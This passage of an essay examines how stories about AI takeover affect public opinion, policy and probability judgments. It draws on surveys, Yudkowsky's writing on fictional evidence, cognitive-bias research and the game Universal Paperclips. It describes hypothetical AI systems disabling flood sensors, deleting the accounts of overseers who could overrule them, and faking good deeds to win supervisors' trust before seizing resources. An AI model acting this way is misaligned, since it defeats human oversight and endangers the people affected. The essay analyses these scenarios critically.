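Another 97 people read published articles about severe dangers from AI, including one that compared AI to nuclear weapons in power. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The evidence for this change was very strong, as their answers were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not. These readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. The results were inconclusive on whether their views about people losing control of AI had changed, which is surprising given what they had just read.

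The reading may not fully explain these changes. Hou and colleagues compared these 97 people only with their own earlier answers, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the second set may have drawn more doubtful answers regardless of the reading. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result more convincing.

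The experiment suggests that what a machine does in a story matters more than whether the narrator says it "decided" or "computed" something. A single session couldn't show whether years of reading about machines that decide things would have an effect.

### Which policies they support

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a test of this accusation, which they summarized for Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's opinion of them. They also gave people a list of popular films and series and asked which they had seen. Half the sample got this list before the questions about weapons, to remind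 them of science fiction, and half got it afterwards.

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder made those who had seen the most even more opposed.

The link with viewing is only a correlation, so science fiction may have made these people wary, or people who were already wary may enjoy films about dangerous machines. The reminder is better evidence because people got it regardless of their tastes, but it had an effect only in a small part of the sample. When Young and Carpenter asked people for their reasons, few mentioned science fiction, and most raised moral or tactical objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign did not depend on whether its name included "killer robots",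 although the phrase seemed to affect press coverage.

Pictures of film villains had little more effect than the label did. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used the March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans to test both pictures and text. Some participants saw a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, another murderous film AI. Others saw Alexa and Siri, harmless personal robots, or no picture. Participants also read that AI would solve many of the world's problems, that it could end humanity, both claims, or neither. The team then asked whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

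The pictures had no significant effect alone and a small effect when combined with the text. Support averaged 2.22 among people who saw the film villains and read the warning, and 2.70 among those who saw Alexa and Siri and read the promise.

About six months later, Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of the same people again. How much science fiction people watched did not by itself predict whether their support for AI had risen or fallen. It mattered in combination with other habits, and in opposite directions:

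- Among people who regularly followed technology news, keen viewers of science fiction ended up more supportive than people who didn't watch it (2.89 against 2.30 in the statistical model).
- Among keen viewers, those who often talked about technology ended up much less supportive than those who never did (1.77 against 2.65).

Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favorable at the time, made the menacing films look implausible, while people may have dwelt on those films in conversation. They did not record any conversations, so this is a guess. The combinations also added less than one percentage point to the share of variation in support that the model explained.

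A complete story may affect people in ways that a label or a picture can't. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. There was no sign that it reduced political trust or people's belief that they could make a difference. The experiments were not about AI, but they suggest that researchers who ask people only about AI could miss an important effect. For example, *R.U.R.* might change what spectators think a rebel is entitled to do, even if it doesn't change their opinion of robots.

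### Do takeover stories distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that discussing machine uprisings leads the public and politicians to neglect biased algorithms, surveillance and lost jobs. This neglect worries them more than the fear of an uprising does.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics who study AI and its future. The interviewees complained that popular stories portray AI as either solving everything or destroying everyone, and they blamed the media, science-fiction writers and large technology companies. One argued that advanced AI is easy to talk about because authors such as Nick Bostrom have supplied wonderful stories about it, but that this does not necessarily make it the greatest risk.

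Many interviewees wanted stories about ordinary uses of AI and about people the usual plots leave out. One with very poor eyesight, for instance, was impatient for a driverless car, though their partner would never trust one.

*Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021), a FrameWorks Institute brief for campaigners, says talk of "robots taking over" is one of the things that make AI hard for people to understand. It also attributes the difficulty to deeper assumptions about intelligence, humanity and technology.

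*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants development to go faster. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants technology to serve marginalized communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the course of AI as already settled, which leaves policymakers to choose between centralized control, no regulation, and giving up hope of reform.

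That reading is strained, even by their own account of the texts. They report that MIRI calls for an international halt or strict limits, and that DAIR thinks communities can reshape or refuse AI. Neither position makes sense if the outcome is settled. A comparison of three texts also can't show what any official did after reading them.

The interviews have a similar limit. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what experts believe about the dominant stories, not the stories themselves. The interviews also date from 2020, and some of the experts dismissed takeover stories by arguing that AI could do only narrow tasks. That objection is less convincing now that AI can do a wider range of tasks.

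Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether headlines about existential risk distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, with 3,000 people, the headlines slightly raised readers' ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms. In the second, also with 3,000, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The drop did not recur in the third, with 4,800 people. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

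The distraction claim therefore poorly describes what people worry about after reading a few headlines. Critics can reply that they were talking about institutions. A person can rate two dangers as serious without worrying less about either, but a parliament has limited sitting days and a research funder has a limited budget. Ratings can't measure this competition, so someone would have to track budgets and legislative calendars as public interest in takeover rises and falls.

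The Budapest interviews give the critics some support, because the students said much more about uprisings than about bias or job losses, especially in the first round. But the interviewers had asked them to describe a very bad future 50 to 100 years away, and few people would answer that with a present-day problem such as biased hiring software.

### Two presidents at the movies

A story can also influence policy by reaching one person with power. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game, nearly causing the computer to launch a real nuclear attack. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on its opening weekend. According to Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether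 it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984, fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

The sequence of events is credible, but the warning did not originate with the film. Kaplan reports that the film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had been writing about such break-ins since 1967. The film brought Ware's concern to a president whom Ware's own paper had not reached.

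Reagan also acted on only half of the plot of *WarGames*. The directive dealt with intruders, but not with the film's other danger, which is that officers have let a machine that can't tell a game from a war control missile launches.

The story about Joe Biden is weaker. When he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and escapes everyone's control. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard cloned voices.

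Reed did not say that the film had changed Biden's mind, and the dates make that unlikely. The film opened in July 2023, after the White House had called in the heads of leading AI companies in May and Biden had met AI researchers in San Francisco in June. Much of the order also concerned issues the film doesn't touch, such as discrimination and workers' rights.

An anecdote like this can show that a film prompted a question, as one probably did for Reagan. To show that the film changed policy, a historian would need evidence of what officials already planned to do, such as drafts from before the screening. Such anecdotes are also a biased sample, because Reagan watched hundreds of films at Camp David and people don't tell stories about the ones that prompted no questions.

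In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter observes that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data. She interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their events, a method that can reveal cases where fiction made no difference as well as cases where it did.

### What a short experiment can miss

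Most of the experiments show people only a two-word label, a few pictures, five headlines or some pages of articles, but the participants had already been exposed to these stories for years. Even people who have never seen *The Terminator* know roughly what happens in it, so showing its robot to one group and not to another tests only the effect of a reminder. If the groups give the same answers, the reminder did little, but the years of exposure may still have had a large and equal effect on both groups. Surveys of viewing habits cover longer exposure, but they can't easily separate the effect of the films from the tastes of the people who choose them.

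Researchers have also tested a narrow range of stories, most of them Hollywood films. There is almost no research on golem tales or on games about AI takeover, apart from the As-If Machine experiments, which bear on what playing a story adds to reading it. A reasonable guess is that people apply the remedy from whichever old plot they know best, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The drainage story would work for a first test. One group could play the version in which the system disables the flood sensors, another the version in which it opens the storm basins, and a third something unrelated. A month later, an interviewer could ask all three groups how such a system might go wrong, how likely that is, how they feel about it, and whether a city should keep the approval step. The first two groups would have faced the same storm and request, so a difference between their answers would come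 from the consequences the author chose.

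## Why a story is not evidence of how likely something is

If the two versions of the drainage story led players to different estimates of how likely such a system is to go wrong, some players would have changed their minds because of something an author made up. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake generalizing from fictional evidence. Vladimir_Nesov's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that somebody invented and selected in order to write fiction.

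In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe these stories, but he thought the stories affected their judgment anyway. He argued that storytellers choose events for their effect on an audience, and that people's minds treat those events much like ones they have observed. A story can therefore change how likely people think something is without giving them any information about how likely it is.

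### Events chosen for effect

Yudkowsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but not much fun to watch.

Yudkowsky thinks viewers can't correct for this just by assuming that every film is too dramatic, because a storyteller, unlike a forecaster, has to commit to one course of events. In his parody of a story that tries to avoid committing, the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent.

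In the comments on GreaterWrong's copy of *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, one reader said that what it described sounded like a video game. Interactive fiction can put a sword on one branch and a crowbar on another, but this doesn't show how likely each branch is. Rolling dice to pick a branch doesn't solve the problem either. Yudkowsky told another commenter that someone who rolls a die and then announces that the stock market will fall has not analyzed the stock market. An analyst has to be able to give probabilities, such as a 60 percent chance that the market will rise and a 40 percent chance that it will fall.

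Probability theory has a test for whether something is evidence. An observation E supports a hypothesis H only if E is more likely when H is true than when H is false:

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

A log from a real drainage works showing 31 commands that switched off sensors would be evidence that pumping systems scored on keeping alarms silent learn to disable their sensors. Such a log would be much more likely if this hypothesis were true than if it were false, so it would raise the odds of the hypothesis. But an author could write the drainage story just as easily in either case, so the story should leave those odds unchanged.

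The fraction can be higher if the author knows something about the subject. The *WarGames* screenwriters consulted Willis Ware, an expert on computer security, so their plot was weak evidence of what he believed. Yudkowsky accepts that a reader can give some weight to how the novelist Vernor Vinge chose to depict a technology, though the choice may not reflect Vinge's own forecast. Asking Vinge would have been a better way to learn his forecast.

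Science fiction's successful predictions are also poor evidence of its reliability. One commenter lists Jules Verne's travel time to the Moon, Arthur C. Clarke's communications satellites and John Brunner's computer worms, then recalls the space pirates who navigated by slide rule while robots served them rum. A fair measure of how well these writers predict the future has to include the failed predictions too.

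### Remembering what never happened

Viewers of *The Terminator* did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. Yudkowsky thinks people instead treat the film's events as having happened in another place. They point out that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone they might use to mention the fall of a fourteenth-century Italian city-state.

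Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence too. Someone had cited a character from one of Vinge's novels as evidence that connecting brains to computers would not increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was making excuses for a fictional character.

Experiments suggest that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that the people who had imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than the other group did. Carroll's explanation was that picturing an event makes it come to mind more easily, and people take this ease as a sign that the event is likely.

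The effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. In 1985 the psychologists Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Imagining it made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Stories could distort judgments about AI takeover in both directions. They could make a robot army seem more likely because it is easy to picture, while a reader who struggles to imagine people gradually forgetting how to run their city's pumps may decide it can't happen.

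Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that if glimpsing a single word can strongly influence people's estimates, a two-hour film could severely distort them. This is doubtful, because psychologists have since failed to reproduce several famous experiments on brief cues, and most of the Budapest students did not expect the futures they had seen in films. Carroll also asked for estimates soon after people imagined an event, so a film seen ten years ago may have a much weaker effect.

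Yudkowsky argues that when a story changes an estimate, it makes judgment worse on average, as any influence other than evidence does. One commenter suggests an exception for people who never read science fiction. They often assume that the future will be the present with jetpacks and silver jumpsuits, so a strange story might move them closer to the truth. But the same story would also affect people whose estimates were already too high, and neither group could tell from the story which way to adjust.

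### Uses that do not depend on evidence

A story can suggest a hypothesis without being evidence for it. An engineer who has played the drainage story might check whether her own system has permission to switch off sensors. If it does, her evidence is the permissions file, though she might never have opened that file without the story.

A thought experiment is a way to work out what follows from a few assumptions. A commenter did this with Asimov's rule against letting a human come to harm. People endanger themselves by climbing rocks and eating ice cream, so a robot that applied the rule strictly would have to lock everyone in padded cells. This follows from the wording of the rule, but whether anyone will build a robot that obeys it is a separate question.

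A story can also prove that a course of events is coherent, which is enough to answer someone who says it is impossible. If an official insists that a city can't flood while its alarm panel stays dark, the drainage story shows how it could. But such a proof fails if any step fails, and authors can easily hide a weak step. By spring the drainage system has deleted the account of everyone who could overrule it, yet nothing in the story explains who gave a pumping program the power to delete accounts. Anyone using that ending as a proof would have to explain this first.

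Mentioning a familiar story also saves time. One commenter compares it to compressing a file in a way that loses some of the content. Asking "Have you seen *The Matrix*?" quickly conveys the idea of a simulated world, but listeners also think of the film's machines, which use human bodies as a power source even though this makes no physical sense.

Another commenter, who had given talks about self-replicating machines that might destroy civilizations, noticed that some listeners took the danger less seriously because it sounded like science fiction. The commenter's rule of thumb is to mention a story only if it is directly relevant, there is a good reason to credit it, and it won't bias people so much that they can't think about the argument.

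### Yudkowsky's own story

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of its three parts is a story in which an AI called Sable causes human extinction. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that the story is not a prediction and that any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few plot choices.

*Why did you pick this setup?* explains that the plot was chosen "because it's plausible and easy to write". A later setting would have required more invented details. It also sketches other ways such a story could begin. In one, AI progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, AI spreads gradually through the economy without any breakthrough, until the systems could push humans aside if they tried. It predicts that the real future will contain so many odd details that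 an accurate account would seem less plausible than the story.

Practical considerations shape even stories meant to inform. AI in Context cut or simplified several plot points in its video of the Sable story to fit the story and the book's main arguments into 40 minutes, as it explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The video's length therefore helped determine which events viewers saw, although it has no bearing on how likely those events are.

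Yudkowsky and Soares say that the arguments in the first part of their book make the case and that the story ties those arguments together. Mechanize, an AI company with a commercial interest in the question, complains in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, which leaves critics to answer an extended metaphor. That complaint fails if the arguments are sound without the stories. But Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the danger feels much more real to some people once they vividly imagine one path to ruin, which is very close to the effect Yudkowsky warned about in 2007. His essay allows for a story that makes an argument easier to follow, but not one that makes the conclusion feel truer.

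They add that ten or a hundred such stories might be even more convincing. That depends on how the stories were chosen. If two people who expect ruin write a hundred stories that end in ruin, they show that they can imagine a hundred such stories, but they don't show what share of possible futures end that way.

They come closer to a real test when they ask skeptics to write an equally detailed story of how everything goes. They say that optimistic versions tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align (to give the goals its makers intend) or unrealistically powerless. A failed attempt would be weak evidence, though, because the Budapest students struggled to imagine happy futures too. Readers would also have to go back to the arguments in the first part of the book to decide what counts as unrealistic.

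### Why detail persuades

Each detail an author adds to a story makes the whole story less likely, or at best no more likely, but readers often feel the opposite. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 Canadian undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose the more probable of two statements:

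- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Eighty-five percent of the students judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The probability that two claims are both true cannot be higher than the probability of either claim. Judging a combination to be more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the students judged by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist much more than she resembles a bank teller.

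The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 other people to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read the phrase that way. Even so, 82 percent rated the combination higher. The error rate fell to 56 percent when people chose which statement to bet on, and to 36 percent among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. The error is also much rarer when people think about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. Some psychologists therefore attribute part of the effect to how people interpret words such as "probable" in ordinary conversation.

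An experiment with forecasters is closer to what happens when people read a story. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

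No forecaster saw both versions, so none could notice the contradiction. Readers of a story are in a similar position because they see the detailed version without first having to judge how likely the outcome is on its own.

The invasion gave the forecasters a cause for the suspension, and a motive can have the same effect. In another of the experiments, people ranked it likelier that a suspect had killed an employee when the description added that he did it to stop the man talking to the police, even though this excludes killings for any other reason, such as revenge. Similarly, the flood in the drainage story would make more sense to readers if the story included an explanation of how the engineers scored the system. But that version would be less probable than "the system causes a flood", which covers floods it causes for any reason.

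### One route and any route

Suppose the takeover at the drainage works requires five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers score the system on silent alarms | 80% | 80% |
| The system learns to pursue silent alarms | 80% | 64% |
| An operator grants it direct control | 80% | 51% |
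| Managers make the arrangement permanent | 80% | 41% |
| It deletes the accounts before anyone stops it | 80% | 33% |

Each step looks likely, but the whole story has only about a one-in-three chance of coming true. Each chance has to be estimated given the earlier steps, because managers who have just heard about a quiet night are more likely to make the arrangement permanent than managers who have never tried it. Multiplying the chances without taking this into account would give too low a result. The same arithmetic applies to any detailed scenario, including *AI 2027*, an account of a race to build advanced AI.

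A takeover could happen in many ways that a given story doesn't include, so the story can be improbable even if takeover is likely. Critics often overlook this when they find a doubtful step in a story and treat the story's improbability as a reason to think takeover improbable. Suppose an old house has 30 water pipes, each with a 5 percent chance of bursting in a hard frost. A story in which the bathroom pipe bursts is probably false. Yet if the pipes burst independently, the chance that at least one will burst is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point when they write that an outcome can be more predictable than the path to it.

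Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge likelihood by imagining scenarios tend to favor an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone. The pattern of errors suggests that people average the two likelihoods. If one route to takeover seems 30 percent likely and another 10 percent, someone who averages them will put the chance of at least one happening at 20 percent, although it cannot be below 30.

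The pipes also show how the argument from many routes can fail. If the owner has turned off the water and drained the system, no pipe will burst, however many there are. Similarly, routes to takeover may all depend on the same step, and then their combined probability can't be higher than that step's.

Lawfare's review of the book lists three open questions on which its thesis depends: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If alignment is easy and developers do it, that rules out many routes to takeover at once. People who disagree about takeover will therefore make more progress by arguing about the steps these routes share than by inventing or attacking another route.

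### Counting endings

Readers of a branching story may also mistake the proportion of endings for a probability. A longer drainage game might have four endings. In one, the engineers notice the bad scoring before they switch the system on, and nothing happens. The other three are takeovers, in which the system deletes the staff's accounts, persuades the managers to abolish the approval step, or takes control of the next city's pumps as well. If the first ending had a probability of 90 percent and the takeovers had probabilities of 4, 3 and 3 percent, takeover would be 10 percent likely, even though it happens in 75 percent of the endings.

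The author may have written three takeovers only because they were more interesting. If the author split the quiet ending into nine, with the engineers noticing the fault on a different day in each, takeovers would be three of 12 endings, or 25 percent. If the author instead combined the three takeovers into one, takeovers would be one of two endings, or 50 percent. The real probability of a takeover would be 10 percent in every version.

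Nobody seems to have tested whether players make this mistake, but people do something similar with cards. *Partition–Edit–Count*, by Fox and Levav, describes an experiment with 104 visitors to a student center. An experimenter shuffled five cards, one of them an ace, and dealt two to the visitor and three to himself. He looked at his own cards and turned over none, one or two of them, never the ace. The visitor then estimated the chance that the ace was among the experimenter's face-down cards.

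The correct answer is always three in five, because the experimenter can find two cards that are not the ace whether or not he holds it. But the median answer fell from three in five when he turned up no cards to one in two when he turned up one card and one in three when he turned up two. Most people had ruled out the cards they could see and treated the rest as equally likely.

Fox and Levav expected people to rely on counting most when they can't easily tell the possibilities apart. Endings are easier to tell apart than face-down cards, so a player who knows something about AI may not count them, though a player with no other information might. A player who replays the game to see each ending once will also have watched the AI take over in three games out of four.

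Playing a takeover game many times doesn't show how likely a real takeover is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that Go programs can judge a position by playing many random games from it to the end. This works because the program follows the real rules of Go. Ten thousand runs of a takeover game would only measure the designer's rule for what follows each choice.

### What happens when a game lists the routes

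Even players who never count endings may think takeover is more likely after seeing several separate routes to it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. An event usually seems more likely when its description is "unpacked" into the specific possibilities it covers.

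The theory gives each description a level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is the support for A divided by the combined support for A and B. Suppose "the AI takes over" has support 2 and "the AI does not take over" has support 8. The judged probability of takeover is then 2/10, or 20 percent. If a game presents three separate routes to takeover, each with support 1.5, their combined support is 4.5 and the judged probability rises to 4.5/12.5, or 36 percent.

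Doctors show the same tendency. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14 percent for dying in the hospital, 26 percent for leaving the hospital but dying within a year, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living longer. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but the averages add up to 164 percent.

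A higher estimate after unpacking isn't always a mistake. In another of the experiments, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford considered a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent. A doctor who had forgotten about appendicitis would be right to raise the estimate after seeing it listed. Likewise, a player who had never thought of takeover through growing dependence on AI may have good reason to raise their estimate of takeover. In the heart attack case, however, every group's estimate was higher than the frequency in the medical literature.

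Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described at similar levels of detail. A game doesn't allow this if it describes three takeovers elaborately and then says in one sentence that all went well. Its author could describe several good outcomes in as much detail as the bad ones. For example, a tester might catch the scoring error, or the city might keep enough trained staff to run the pumps by hand.

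Unpacking an event into specific examples does not always make people judge it more likely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples had no effect and listing atypical ones lowered the judged probability. A game whose only route to takeover is bizarre might therefore make takeover seem less likely.

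A designer could try to stop players from judging likelihood by counting endings by printing each ending's probability beside it, but this may push their estimates too low. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told online participants that everyone had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also read about seven kinds of flea that carried it, each with its own probability, such as 8 percent. The small separate numbers made the infection seem less likely, even though participants had just read the total.

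### What a story can change

A story can legitimately change which possibilities a reader considers. Yudkowsky's essay helps explain why this matters, although he uses the point against films. Suppose a detective is looking for a thief in a town of 1,024 houses. If each yes-or-no answer halves the number of houses left, she needs ten answers to find the right one. Eight of those answers go to narrowing the search to four houses. A detective who starts by asking whether the thief lives at number 14 has skipped that narrowing. Yudkowsky thinks people do the same when they begin by asking whether AI will put everyone in capsules, as in *The Matrix*.

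A scenario in a story is worth investigating if the author had a reason to choose it. An author who starts with how engineers score their AI systems and works out what could go wrong is more likely to suggest a useful possibility than one who starts with a dramatic disaster. The reader still has to investigate either suggestion.

Yudkowsky worries most that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imaginations. This danger is probably greatest for someone who knows only one story, and smaller for someone who has read many conflicting ones.

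Stories can also change which questions people ask. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which left out every other possibility. He thinks *The Matrix* leads people to ask who would win a war between humans and machines. The drainage story prompts less exciting questions, such as whether the system can switch off the instruments people use to monitor it, and who could still overrule it next spring. A city can look for the answers in its own contracts, permission files and command logs.

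## What playing adds to reading

A printed story can bring a neglected possibility to a reader's attention just as well as a game can. People who make games about AI takeover usually hope to do more, because they think someone who has to act will learn things a reader would miss. Ian Bogost, who studies and designs games, has a theory of how this could work, and two large experiments published in October 2026 give some idea of whether it does.

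### Rules as arguments

A designer can persuade players without stating a conclusion. In *The Rhetoric of Video Games*, Bogost (2008) calls this procedural rhetoric, which means making an argument by writing rules of behavior. Players discover the argument by trying things and seeing what happens.

One of Bogost's examples is *The McDonald's Videogame*, by the Italian art collective Molleindustria. The player runs a fast-food company's pastures, slaughterhouse, restaurant and head office. Farmland is scarce, so the player bribes a governor for more. The restaurant can't meet demand without growth hormones, which anger health campaigners. A player who avoids all of this can't succeed for long, so the designers don't have to call the industry corrupt. *Introduction to the Issue*, an essay on Bogost's idea, points out that an article can describe how beef gets into a Happy Meal, but the game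 makes the player slaughter the cow and serve the tainted meat.

Bogost designed *Take Back Illinois* for the Illinois House Republicans before the 2004 election. In one part, the player has a year to improve public health by sending sick people to doctors. If the player leaves the limit on certain malpractice damages high, insurance stays expensive, doctors leave the state and their offices go dark. The player cannot win this part without lowering the limit, which was the party's policy.

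Bogost denies that this brainwashes anyone. He says players come to understand the candidates' position and can then accept or reject it. That is fair, but they can't find out from the game whether the position is correct. In Bogost's game, doctors leave Illinois because he wrote a rule that makes them leave, just as a rule in *SimCity* made riots follow tax rises.

### *Universal Paperclips*

In *Universal Paperclips* (2017), a free browser game by Frank Lantz, the player is an AI that makes paperclips. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and suggested that it would turn first the Earth and then much of space into factories. GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* describes the game as starting in a humble factory and ending "somewhere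 after the fall of humanity".

In Universal Paperclips, the player begins with a button that makes one paperclip. Selling paperclips pays for wire and for machines that make more paperclips. After 2,000 paperclips, the player starts to receive trust, which buys processors and memory. The player earns trust by reaching production targets and completing projects. According to the game's fan-maintained wiki, a cure for cancer earns 10 units of trust, world peace 12, an end to global warming 15 and a cure for baldness 20. The player can also buy trust one unit at a time with cash gifts to the AI's supervisors, though the price doubles with each gift. With 100 units, the player can release the HypnoDrones, which the game calls "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". A message then announces that all of Earth's resources are available for making paperclips.

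In the second stage the player covers the planet with drones, factories and solar farms, and no longer needs trust. In the third, the player sends self-copying probes into space to turn whatever they find into paperclips. Some copies stop sharing the goal (the game's term is "value drift"), and the player has to fight them. When no other matter is left, the leader of the drifters offers the player exile in a new universe. A player who refuses the offer dismantles the probes, the factories and finally the AI's own memory to make the last few paperclips, for a total of about 3 × 10⁵⁵.

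Most players would say they care more about people than about paperclips, yet they press the button. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) explains this partly by what the screen leaves out. The screen shows only what matters for making paperclips, so humanity appears as a percentage labeled "Public Demand" and as a stock of trust. Once the drones are out, people disappear from the screen and the player never learns what happened to them. The player can lose track of people without ever deciding to harm them.

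Schmalzer's other explanation is that the player and the machine have the same instruction. He compares the game's rhythm of rising numbers to the trance that slot-machine gamblers describe, and quotes Lantz's remark that an addictive game shows players what it is like to be "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". Lantz has a point about the feeling, but players keep clicking because they are curious about what the next button unlocks and know that nobody will get hurt. A trained AI system would have neither reason, so the players' behavior is poor evidence that such a system would do the same. Schmalzer also grants that the player never sees what the machine sees, since a computer would not need a screen full of buttons to read its own memory.

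### What players find out, and what Lantz decided

Some of the game's lessons don't depend on the numbers Lantz chose. Players want money, processors and trust without being told to, because these are useful for making paperclips. They would be equally useful for making bottles or curing diseases. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as resources and their own survival.

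Players also learn that good deeds can be poor evidence of good intentions. For most of the first stage, a supervisor would see a machine that cures cancer and ends wars. The player knows that the cure for cancer was a way to earn 10 units of trust, half as many as the cure for baldness. A machine that cared about patients would have produced the same cure, so supervisors can't tell the two machines apart by their results. An essay could explain this in a paragraph, but players may remember it better because they did the faking themselves.

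The drifting probes offer a less familiar lesson. The player built these copies to pursue a goal but can't guarantee that they will keep pursuing it, which is the same problem the supervisors had with the player.

Lantz decided the most disputed matters in advance:

- **The goal.** The AI wants paperclips from the first click, so the game can't show how a system would come to have such a goal.
- **The supervisors.** They hand over trust whenever the player meets a target. They accept the gifts without asking why a paperclip machine is giving them money. A player who runs out of funds and begs them for more wire loses one unit of trust, but bribing them costs none.
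- **The takeover.** Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* points out that the game never reveals how the HypnoDrones work. People who disagree about AI takeover argue over whether a machine could overpower everyone at once, and in the game this happens at the press of a button.
- **The way forward.** As in *Take Back Illinois*, a player can't get to the end without adopting the designer's policy. Someone who would rather leave humanity in charge can only stop playing.

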